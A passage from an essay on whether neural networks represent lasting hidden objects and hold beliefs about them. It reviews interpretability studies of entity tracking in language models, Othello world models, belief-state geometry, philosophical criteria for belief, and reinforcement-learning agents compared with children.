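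Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that order labels also become unreliable in longer lists. They distinguish three ways of retrieving an answer. A positional mechanism looks up the pair at a certain place in the list. A lexical mechanism looks up whatever goes with a certain word, such as "Box A". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which works only if that word occurs in the text.

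All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activity between texts designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different one. Their example uses people and the food they like, but the same test works with boxes. Suppose the original text says that Box A holds the apple, Box B the key, Box C the coin and Box D the pen, and the question is about Box D. The second text says, in this order, that Box B holds the apple, Box A the coin, Box C the key and Box D the pen, and the question is about Box A. The experimenter takes the activity at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copies it into the first. The table shows the answer each mechanism would then produce for the first text, where the correct answer is the pen.

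| Mechanism | What the copied activity specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Key |
| Lexical | The partner of "Box A" | Apple |
| Reflexive | The word "coin" | Coin |

When a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was given a list of 20 groups of three items, the positional mechanism alone controlled its answers about groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. A formula combining all three predicted the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar mixtures in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

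The sentence "The apple is in Box A" shows why a model needs the reflexive mechanism. The word "apple" comes before the box, so its code can't contain the box's name, and a search for a word marked "Box A" would miss it. The model first has to get from "Box A" to a pointer to "apple", and then follow the pointer back.

These three mechanisms explain how a model retrieves a fact from the text, but to follow the apple, a model also has to recognise that the fact is out of date. If it applied the mechanisms only to the first sentence, it would still retrieve the apple as the contents of Box A after the apple had moved.

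### When the apple moves

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for an updated record of where each object is. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions to put an object into a box, remove one or move one, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The researchers trained one set of linear probes on the model's activations at the last word to read the location of each object, and another set to read only whether each object was in the box named in that phrase.

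In CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters, the probes for the locations of objects mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The probes for the box that the question asked about were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model also did not seem to go through the changes in order once it reached the question. If it had, the probes should have read the box's earlier contents best in earlier layers and its final contents best in later layers, but they read both best at around the same depth. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps no running record of the boxes, and instead gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question identifies the box.

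Failed linear probes are weak evidence that information is missing, and the model could also spread a record over many tokens. The researchers also checked the codes for the instructions themselves and found no updated contents there either. Their better evidence comes from how the model handles an object that leaves a box. The model attaches a "remove tag" to the object's word in the instruction, which makes it less likely to name that object later. Probes could also read the removal from the box's number. Erasing it there did not bring the object back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the object's word did. The tag that affects the answer therefore applies to every object with that name, whichever box it was in.

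Tang and colleagues describe a move as a removal plus a placement. The apple would get a remove tag, and Box B would get a mark that the apple is now there. This would usually give the right answer in texts where each name stands for one object. But the researchers predicted that it would fail in three situations, and tested each with 300 texts. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the object was wrongly missing from the answer.

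| Situation | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The instructions remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills. It helped less with the peaches, probably because the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

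The hat result is debatable because a reader might assume that the instruction had the wrong box number and that the hat was gone. The pills are more informative about lasting objects. A model with a separate record for each pill should not lose both when one leaves, but a model that relies on the word "pill" could. The larger model made this mistake about half as often and handled the returning peach almost perfectly, so it may rely on more than the tag. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

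The second sentence of the text about the apple also names both the apple and Box B, so a model could copy the answer from there without working out what changed. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects like this makes models less likely to track changes. In earlier work by other researchers, small models trained to follow a series of shuffles did combine the changes layer by layer.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, removed this shortcut by using a swap. If the second sentence were "Swap the items of Box A and Box B", it would name neither the apple nor the key. A model that updated its record at this point would then have codes that placed the key in Box A and the apple in Box B. Alternatively, it could leave the original labels alone and change only the label it searches for:

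ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other label

Asked about Box A, whose label is 1, it would search for label 2 and find the key where the first sentence mentioned it.

Oh and Demberg found mostly the second pattern in four Gemma and Llama models. They took a model's activity on a text with a different arrangement of objects and copied it into the original run, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon before the answer. Copying at the full stop mainly affected the answer about one box, although a complete updated record should have affected the answers about all of them. Copying at the colon affected all the answers. This difference isn't very informative, because the model has to assemble the answer at the colon on either account. The more informative result is that information about the object went directly from its original mention to the answer, without passing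 through the code of its new box.

In the smaller Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads controlled which place in the list the model read from. When Oh and Demberg copied only this group's attention pattern from a text that required reading from a different place, the score of the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. In a control where the texts differed only in their objects, the score of the other text's object rose by 0.26, so the heads evidently passed on the place but not the object there.

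The swap sentence still has an effect before the question, because the model seems to store some information about which boxes changed places, but the model works out the resulting arrangement later. The details differ between models, and the labels at the earlier words matter more in the Llama models. Results were similar with more boxes and an irrelevant swap, but Oh and Demberg have not tested several relevant swaps in a row, which should make it harder to delay working out the arrangement.

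### A board that the network works out at every move

Board games offer another test, because the moves together determine the position, but no single move describes it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, but no disc ever leaves its square.

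Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict legal Othello moves from the moves so far. It learned from 20 million random games and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, since a version whose training data excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

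Linear probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty at least 20% of the time, but more powerful, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and the network's predicted moves mostly became those legal on the altered board. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on this debate, gives a reason to doubt the probes, which is that the activity might be only a compressed list of moves from which a nonlinear probe had learned to compute the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this warning.

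Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for probes that classified discs as black or white. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity. After such a change, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves for the altered board, compared with 2.72 if the change had had no effect.

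These codes make Othello useful for distinguishing a lasting object from a lasting code. Suppose a black disc stays black for ten turns. Its code alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the players take turns. The network still retains the colour, because whose turn it is and whose disc it is together determine it, but it has no simple code for "black" that stays the same throughout. By contrast, Traub and colleagues' slots last whatever happens to the object.

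The network also can't keep updating the previous board throughout a game. At each layer, a token can use only what earlier tokens had computed up to the layer below. If every new board depended on the finished board before it, each move would need another layer, and eight layers would cover only about eight of a game's 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues make this point after finding that the network encodes which discs a move has just flipped. That information would help update the previous board, but the network must work out much of the position from the list of moves.

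*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a network as either relying on superficial statistics or continuously maintaining a representation of the Othello board. This leaves out a third possibility, that the network computes an accurate board at every move without maintaining one in between. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the game as a process that updates the board move by move. Othello does work this way, but a network that predicts the game need not.

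Later research has also complicated the idea of a single, orderly board inside the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier studies found the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the network's representation of the board still affected its predictions at this stage, so the network may use both the board and simpler shortcuts. The essay on world models describes a 2024 report by a group of students, who concluded that the network computes the board from many local rules. One rule marks the squares B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if the last move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The essay presents this as a sign that the network lacks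 an abstract model, but says the report had apparently not been peer reviewed.

Local rules could still produce a state that represents the board, because a representation doesn't have to come from an elegant calculation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show whether any of the models carries a representation of the board from one move to the next.

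Extending the editing experiments could help to find out. Li and colleagues had to repeat their change in successive layers because the network partly restored the real board from information they had not altered. An experimenter could change one disc after move 20, let the game go on and check how the network represents the board after move 25. The change should last if the network carried the altered board forward, but the disc should return to its real colour if the network worked out the position from the moves.

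Even then, Othello could not show whether a network follows an object to a new place, since a disc stays on its square. It doesn't test permanence very well either, because a square stays occupied once a player has put a disc on it, and the network only needs to check whether that move is in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network does much of this in its first layer, where a probe could tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. The disc's colour is harder to compute, but this only requires tracking a changing property of a disc that is certain to still be there.

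### Whether recomputing is enough

One could argue that a model which recomputes the apple's location has a substitute for representing a lasting apple, because the text stores the information and the model only reads it. If no state places the apple in Box B before the question, then nothing in the model meets the definition of a representation of that fact until the question arrives. The first sentence also remains in the input, so the model never quite has to rely on memory. Removing that sentence and its codes would leave little from which to recover the apple's original location.

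But a state does not have to last to represent something that lasts. A bank could store only the transactions on an account and add them up whenever a customer asks for the balance. The account would still exist between those requests, because every transaction carries the same account number. Brains may also keep some memories without sustained firing. When a model answers that the apple is in Box B, a state that exists for only a few layers could represent it as the same apple that was in Box A. Keeping the text also preserves the apple's earlier place, which an updated record might no longer contain.

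The comparison with the bank also suggests that for recomputing to count as following an object, something must connect the earlier and later facts as facts about one thing, as the account number does. In the experiments with boxes, the word "apple" or "pill" often seems to make this connection. That works while every object has its own name, but CodeLlama's failures with the two pills show that it can fail when objects share a name. Vision models face a similar problem with identical red cars. So a model could answer every question about the apple correctly by following its name, even if it had no way of following the apple as a particular object. This problem remains even if we set aside the philosophers' challenge that a language model's states are only ever about words.

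Research on changing properties raises the same doubt. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small language models texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but had a different colour yesterday, or has one in a painting, a dream or somebody's belief. They found that a small part of a model's activity selects which colour it retrieves, and that a selector learned from one kind of context also worked for others. They report that the model reads the colour from the text again when it needs it, instead of keeping track of it throughout. Yesterday's cup is an earlier stage of the same cup, but the painted cup is not. If one mechanism serves both, its success doesn't show that the model represents a cup lasting through a change of colour. The models do preserve some differences between kinds of context, so they may still represent a lasting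 cup in another way.

Recomputing also doesn't guarantee that the answers are consistent. A record with a single location for the apple can't place it in both boxes, but a model that searches separately for the contents of Box A and Box B could find the apple twice or not at all. The hat that disappears from Box 3 because of an instruction about Box 0 is an example of the second failure. Since object permanence involves treating an object as being in a particular place, a model should give compatible answers about all the boxes, not just the right answer about one.

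The models in these experiments had to answer immediately. A model that first writes "Box B now contains the key and the apple" adds an updated record to its own input, and can use that sentence when producing later words instead of repeating the search. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because the remove tags weaken over long texts, and each step shortens the stretch over which the model depends on them. Because the record is in the text, researchers could easily check whether the model uses it by changing the written sentence.

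A better test of whether a model follows objects would use two apples with the same description. One would start in Box A and the other in Box B, and they would swap places several times, following instructions that name only the boxes. The model would then be asked where the apple that started in Box A is now. Searching for "apple" or listing the boxes' current contents would not help, because the two apples look the same in every arrangement. To answer reliably, the model would have to trace one apple from box to box, either after each swap or only at the end.

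## The view that a state which follows an object is a belief

A network that could follow one of two identical apples from box to box would come close to representing a lasting object. Some people would also say that the network believes the apple is in Box B, but they can mean different things by this. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if crediting it with one is the best way to predict its behaviour. Engineers use "belief state" for a probability distribution over facts that a system can't observe, and a network can encode one of these without having a belief in either philosophical sense.

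### The role of a belief

Someone who believes that the ball is in the box has usually seen it go in. She looks there if she wants the ball, concludes that the box isn't empty, and is surprised if the box is opened and the ball isn't there. Functionalists identify the belief with whatever state plays this role, in a brain or a computer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers apply this idea to neural networks. They pick a candidate state, list the functions that common sense associates with a belief, and credit the network with the belief if the state performs those functions.

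This is probably the most promising case for belief, because experimenters can check its requirements. They can use a probe to test whether a state depends on the ball having gone in, and intervene on the state to see what it affects. It is harder to decide how much of the list a state has to cover to count as a belief. A state in a video model could depend on the ball going in and lead to a prediction of the ball coming out. But the model doesn't want the ball and can't look for it, so the state lacks a large part of a belief's ordinary role.

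Interpretationists start from behaviour and don't need to find any particular state inside the system. Donald Davidson held that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if we begin by assuming that most are true (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). David Lewis proposed a version in which we also expect the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Suppose somebody takes the ball out through the back of the closed box. A system that still predicts a ball is making a mistake anyone would make, which counts in favour of crediting it with a belief.

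A description of the system in terms of beliefs must also predict its behaviour better than a simpler description does. Xie and Alanwar's first predictor for films of hands fails this test, because the rule "a hand that has held a coin will show a coin" describes its output better than any belief about where the coin is. Their predictor trained on boxes is a better candidate for having beliefs, at least in scenes from the same drawing program.

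### A belief state in numbers

The engineering sense is the most exact of the three. Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen. At each step there is a 99% chance that it stays there, and a 1% chance that it rolls away for good. After ten steps with no view behind the screen, the probability that it is still there is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Now a camera gets a brief glimpse behind the screen and shows nothing. Glimpses like this miss the ball half the time when it is there, and they always show nothing when it is gone. Bayes' rule combines the two possibilities:

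(0.904 × 0.5) / (0.904 × 0.5 + 0.096 × 1) = 0.452 / 0.548 ≈ 0.83

A second empty glimpse immediately afterwards would lower the probability to about 0.70, and a glimpse of the ball would raise it to 1.

The belief state here is the probability of 0.83 that the ball is still there and 0.17 that it has gone. It changes with every step and every glimpse. The 0.99 is an assumption about how balls behave behind screens, and none of these observations changes it. A system that assumed 0.9 instead would give the ball a probability of 0.35 after ten steps and 0.21 after the empty glimpse. Two systems can therefore update correctly on the same evidence and still reach very different probabilities, because they started from different assumptions.

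Object permanence also requires representing where the object is. If the ball might be in either of two boxes, the belief state needs a probability for each box and another for the ball being gone. These have to add up to 1, so evidence that the ball isn't in one box raises the probability that it's in the other.

None of this settles whether a system believes anything in the philosophers' senses. If someone works out the 0.83 on paper, the paper carries the belief state but doesn't believe that the ball is behind the screen. Functionalists would ask what the number does once a system has computed it, and interpretationists would ask whether the system behaves as if the ball is probably there. A person can also believe that her keys are in the drawer without having a belief state, which would require a probability for every other place they could be.

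### Belief states inside transformers

Engineers developed belief states, which are probability distributions over the possible states of a system, for agents that have to act without seeing everything that matters. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces this work to 1965. It credits Shai, Marzen and colleagues' *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) with first showing that a transformer trained to predict the next token encodes these distributions.

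Shai and colleagues used artificial sequences from processes with hidden states. One simple process prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who knows this but not where the sequence began has to work out the current position from the digits. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", the 0 is equally likely to have been the random digit, in which case the next digit is 0, or the start of a new round, in which case it is 1. The chance of a 0 is therefore 50% after both pairs, but the belief states differ and lead to different predictions about later digits.

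While a box stays shut, one with a ball inside looks the same as an empty one, so the prediction for the next frame is the same for both. Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained only to predict the next token still benefits from preserving such differences, because they affect later predictions. This is a good theoretical reason to expect training on prediction to produce something like memory for hidden objects. But the argument applies to near-optimal predictors whose training later rewards them for preserving the difference. It is weaker for V-JEPA 2, which can often fill in a masked block from its surroundings.

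The rule for updating a belief state η when token *x* arrives is

η′ = η*T*ₓ / sum(η*T*ₓ)

Here η lists the probabilities of the hidden states. The table *T*ₓ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the chance that the process moves from one to the other while producing *x*. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the simple case of the empty glimpse behind the screen, the rule halves the probability of "still there", leaves the probability of "gone" unchanged, and then rescales both.

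In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. Each belief state in this process is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the 64-dimensional activity of the network's last layer. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe placed all the points near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the probe alone.

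Another process had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-token prediction. The distances between these states in the network's activity closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network preserved distinctions that did not affect its next-token prediction. However, no single layer contained the whole pattern, and the probe needed the activity of all layers at once. Shai and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating.

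Later work extended this to ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data. After several thousand letters, the models' predictions stopped improving, and linear probes could then recover the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

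The predictions alone would not have revealed this. In the largest model, they were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a separate readout of the model's internal activity could predict better than the model itself did. Similarly, V-JEPA 2's encoder had information about the closed box that the predictor's output didn't reflect.

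Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the model's activity at the last ten letters with a different one. Doing this in the final third of the layers shifted the model's prediction towards the one that fitted the inserted state. Inserting a random belief state produced no such shift. However, the next-token prediction is one part of a belief state, and that part alone might have caused the effect. We don't know whether the rest of the belief state influences predictions further ahead. For a ball in a closed box, the rest is the part that matters, because it would have to affect what the model predicts when the lid opens.

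Most of these sequences don't resemble human writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced the text of whole documents. A model trained on these documents encoded a noisier version of an ideal observer's belief state. Much of this didn't require knowing how the states follow one another, since a control model that had seen the same eight states came within about 0.08 of the first model's R².

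A belief state for everyday scenes would also be enormous. Ten objects can be arranged in seven boxes in 7¹⁰ ways, or about 280 million, and a full distribution needs a probability for each. Shai and colleagues accept that networks would have to compress belief states in realistic settings, and call finding out what the networks keep a crucial task for future research. Networks may not keep even a simple record of where things are, since the experiments on CodeLlama found no running record of the boxes' contents even in texts where every location was certain.

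### Four criteria for something like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a standard that draws on the philosophical theories but suits the evidence available for language models. One can test whether a person thinks *P* more likely than *Q* by letting her choose between a dollar if *P* is true and a dollar if *Q* is true. Language models can't spend a dollar and may not have preferences, but researchers can read and change every number inside them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees.

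Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds, and states that are mostly wrong can't do that. But many other properties correlate with truth in a test set, such as being easy to verify online. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to their test of earlier probes, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

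Requiring coherence rules out some of these properties that can be mistaken for truth. If a model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. The marks should also extend to sentences joined by words like "and". Coherence is not sufficient either, because "most Westerners believe this" behaves in much the same way as "this is true".

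Uniformity requires a model to mark truth in the same way for cities, numbers, job applicants and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it largely for practical reasons. A probe that works on every subject can show what a model treats as true on questions whose answers researchers don't know. A model with a different code for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but no single state would carry them.

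Use is the hardest to establish. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and the experimenter then changes its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, the mark seems to function as a belief. It would be weaker evidence if the model only changed its answer from "true" to "false" when asked about umbrellas. Even the recommendation test depends on knowing the model's goal, since true beliefs also help a model whose goal is to deceive.

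Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main stream of activity through the layers and on individual attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and pushing the activity along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

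Moderate coherence weakens this case, because Davidson and Lewis treat coherence as a condition for having any beliefs at all. The evidence for uniformity is also limited. When a probe trained on many subjects succeeds, this shows that the subjects share a direction, but not that the model relies on that direction in every subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that training after the prediction stage reorganises how a model encodes truth, moving its code for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) further from its codes for other kinds of truth. The degree of uniformity can therefore differ between two versions of the same model.

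### The hidden ball by the same criteria

A video model has no sentences to mark as true, so the criteria need some adapting. The candidate belief is a state that represents the ball as being in the closed box. V-JEPA 2's predictor, as released by Meta, fails the first criterion because it nearly always predicts background in the opened box. The table gives a verdict for the two better candidates, based on Xie and Alanwar's experiments.

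| Criterion | The encoder's state for the closed box | The predictor after training on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Met for drawn boxes, poor for real hands | Met in scenes like those in training |
| Coherence | Untested | Untested |
| Uniformity | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Use | Barely met | Partly tested |

The scenes do not test coherence, because each one tests only whether one ball is in one place. The comparison with two reference worlds always counts the ball as present or absent, so it could not reveal a network that treated the ball as being in two places at once. A suitable test would use two closed boxes and check whether evidence that the ball is in one reduces the network's expectation that it is in the other.

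The evidence on uniformity is indirect. The encoder had difficulty with filmed hands, and predictors that had learned to follow a ball behind a mask were unreliable with closed boxes. Both results suggest that the networks deal separately with different ways of hiding an object. But no experiment has checked whether one probe can read a hidden object's location across screens, boxes and hands.

Some state in the retrained predictor's network must carry the information that the ball went in, because the prediction depends on it. Researchers have not yet changed that state while the box is shut to see whether the prediction changes accordingly. Even if it did, this would only show that the network uses the state to make predictions, and a belief may have to do more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how beliefs should change over time, so their criteria don't cover the same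 predictor's tendency to keep predicting the ball when its hiding place reappeared empty.

Loci-Looped, the network with a slot for each object, does somewhat better on accuracy and use. It also has a kind of coherence by design, because each slot gives its object only one position. Its weak point is again uniformity.

### The argument from action

Goldstein and Levinstein think that even good internal representations are not enough for belief, which also requires dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of the two, and that a system with both has beliefs. They consider the evidence for representations in language models quite strong, so the remaining question is whether these models have stable dispositions to act.

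A chatbot's actions are mostly things it writes. If it tells a user to look for the apple in Box B, one could explain this by saying that it wants to help and believes the apple is there. That explanation works only if the chatbot keeps giving compatible advice when the user rephrases the question or gives a different reason for wanting the apple. If the answer changes with the wording, it is simpler to say that the model is continuing the text. Goldstein and Levinstein find signs of suitably rich plans in how language models behave in games, but they don't consider the data decisive. They also mention a more direct argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who infer that language models have beliefs and desires from their ability to answer questions and make suggestions.

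An obvious objection, especially for video models, is that a predictor does nothing with its states. V-JEPA 2's predictor turns codes into other codes, which have no further effect unless someone connects it to another system. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a related argument by Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They give the familiar reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, but this doesn't show that a predictor acts on what it tracks.

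If producing a prediction counted as a kind of action, belief would be very easy to have, because a weather forecasting program would act on its beliefs whenever it printed a map. One could also reply that a completely paralysed person still has beliefs, but she also still has wishes and plans, and would look in the box if she could. A bare video predictor has nothing that corresponds to wanting the ball, so its inability to act isn't the only reason it doesn't search.

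The objection is much weaker when the predictor is part of a larger system. If the predictor in the robot version of V-JEPA 2 represented a ball as being in a closed drawer, and the arm opened the drawer to get it, that state would play much of the role of a belief. A functionalist can say that the belief belongs to the whole robot, even if it seems strange that adding an arm could turn a state into a belief. A state has a role only within a system, and the predictor alone lacked the parts needed to give its state this role.

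### Agents that have to find what they saw disappear

When a system can act, researchers can test whether it uses information about a hidden object by seeing if it goes to look for the object. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared such systems with 30 children aged four to seven. Both played in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where the aim is to reach coloured balls before time runs out (Voudouris, 2023, *The Animal-AI Environment*).

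The agents learned by trial and error, using either PPO or Dreamer-v3. PPO directly adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model, which it uses to predict what will happen next. For each method, the researchers trained five agents on different selections of tasks.

In the main tasks, the ball fell into one of three cups, fell into one of several holes in the floor, or rolled behind a wall. Each had a control version in which the ball stayed visible. An agent could do well on the cup and hole tasks by going to where it had last seen the ball. Some of the wall tasks therefore went dark while the ball was halfway between the two sides, so the player had to infer where it had gone. An agent could solve many of those by always going behind the largest wall, but that didn't help with the cups and holes.

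Voudouris and colleagues also wrote a simple program that approaches any ball it can see, avoids danger and steers around walls, but has no memory of objects. It shows how well an agent can do on the tasks without object permanence. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the children, this program, three of the Dreamer agents and agents that moved at random.

| | Basic tasks | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Holes, visible | Holes, hidden | Walls, visible | Walls, hidden |
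|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Program without memory | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic tasks | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic and visible tasks | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer, also trained on some hidden tasks | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Random movement | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

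Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. The clearest evidence comes from the tasks with holes. The Dreamer agent trained on basic and visible tasks reached the ball about as often as the children when the ball stayed in view, but in only 6% of tasks when it was hidden. The agent could evidently steer to a hole, so it had trouble either choosing the right one or setting out without a ball in sight.

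We can learn less about permanence from the other results. None of the Dreamer agents could do the cup tasks even when the ball was visible, so their failure with hidden balls might have many causes. The agents with broader training did worse than random movement on the basic tasks, which suggests that they had not learned to play the game reliably. The program without memory passed 49% of the hidden-wall tasks, so the 25% score there is little evidence of permanence. The children passed only about two thirds of the hidden tasks, although children of this age have long had object permanence, so the scores partly measure skill with a game controller.

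The PPO agents did worse still, and none passed more than 7% of any type of hidden task. Learning a world model may have helped the Dreamer agents, but only one agent was trained for each combination of method and task selection, so the difference could also be due to chance in training. All these agents trained from scratch for 2 to 10 million steps. An agent that plans with a large pretrained video model might do much better, and it could be tested on the same tasks.

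The comparison measured only the agents' behaviour. That could be enough for an interpretationist, because anyone who attributed beliefs about hidden balls to the Dreamer agents would have predicted their behaviour badly. A functionalist would also want to look inside an agent that succeeds. Researchers could probe the internal state of Dreamer's world model for the ball's location while the ball is out of sight. They could then edit that state to encode a different hole and see where the agent goes.

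## The view that object permanence in a network is an assumption

Suppose an experimenter edits an agent's internal state so that it represents a hidden ball as being in a different hole, and the agent then goes to that hole. This would be good evidence that the agent has a state that represents the ball's location, but it wouldn't show that anything in the agent represents the general principle that hidden objects continue to exist. A network might have a state representing that a particular ball is still there, while the general principle is only a pattern in its processing.

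Such a pattern is an assumption, meaning a regularity that a system's processing relies on, whether or not any internal state stands for it. In the earlier calculation, the fixed 99% chance that a ball stays behind its screen was an assumption, which no observation could change. A neural network would normally hold the claim that objects persist in a different place from the claim that a ball is in this box. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* distinguishes a model's activations, which are temporary and depend on the current input, from its weights, the more permanent connection strengths that encode what it has learned. A state for the ball in this box would have to be in the activations, because it must change when the ball is added or removed. Objects persist in every ordinary clip, so training can build that regularity into the weights, and no activation has to stand for it.

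A network can represent the general principle that hidden objects continue to exist without keeping track of a particular hidden object, and vice versa. A language model may state the principle but still omit one pill from its answer because a different pill has left another box. A video predictor could carry a code for a ball from frame to frame without having any code for the principle.

The modest version of the view is only that the general principle is an assumption. A bolder version extends this to the particular ball, so that even a network that correctly predicts the ball in the opened box has no belief about it. Several arguments from the philosophy of mind bear on these two versions, though most were made about people or chess programs.

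### What a chess program "thinks"

Daniel Dennett reported a chess programmer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, who can expect to chase that queen around the board. But no line of code or data structure in the program means "get the queen out early". The tendency results from how the program's other processes work together.

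This view rests on the premise that describing a system as having thoughts can predict its behaviour without matching any state inside it. For example, after V-JEPA 2's predictor has been trained on boxes, the description "it thinks that things stay in boxes" predicts its output very well in scenes made with the same drawing program as the training scenes. Yet the network may contain only weights that convert the code for a ball entering a box into the code for a ball in the opened box.

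Shea (2021) describes this difference more exactly in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. He calls a representation explicit if it is a physical item on which the system carries out computations. Information is implicit if the system has it only as a disposition to move from one explicit representation to another, so the system can use it only when those particular representations occur. The predictor could have one explicit representation of the ball going into the box and another of the ball in the opened box, with only the step between them reflecting the persistence of objects. It could then apply the principle to a ball but couldn't reason about the principle itself.

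Whether this rules out belief depends on whether a belief requires an internal representation with the same content. Jerry Fodor and others have held that it does, and on that view the chess program has no belief about when to move its queen. Dennett, an interpretationist, used the example to argue against that requirement. According to Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), he holds that if it makes sense to interpret a chess computer as believing that taking the queen will give an advantage, that interpretation is a good theory of the computer. On his view, the predictor's object permanence could be both an assumption and a belief.

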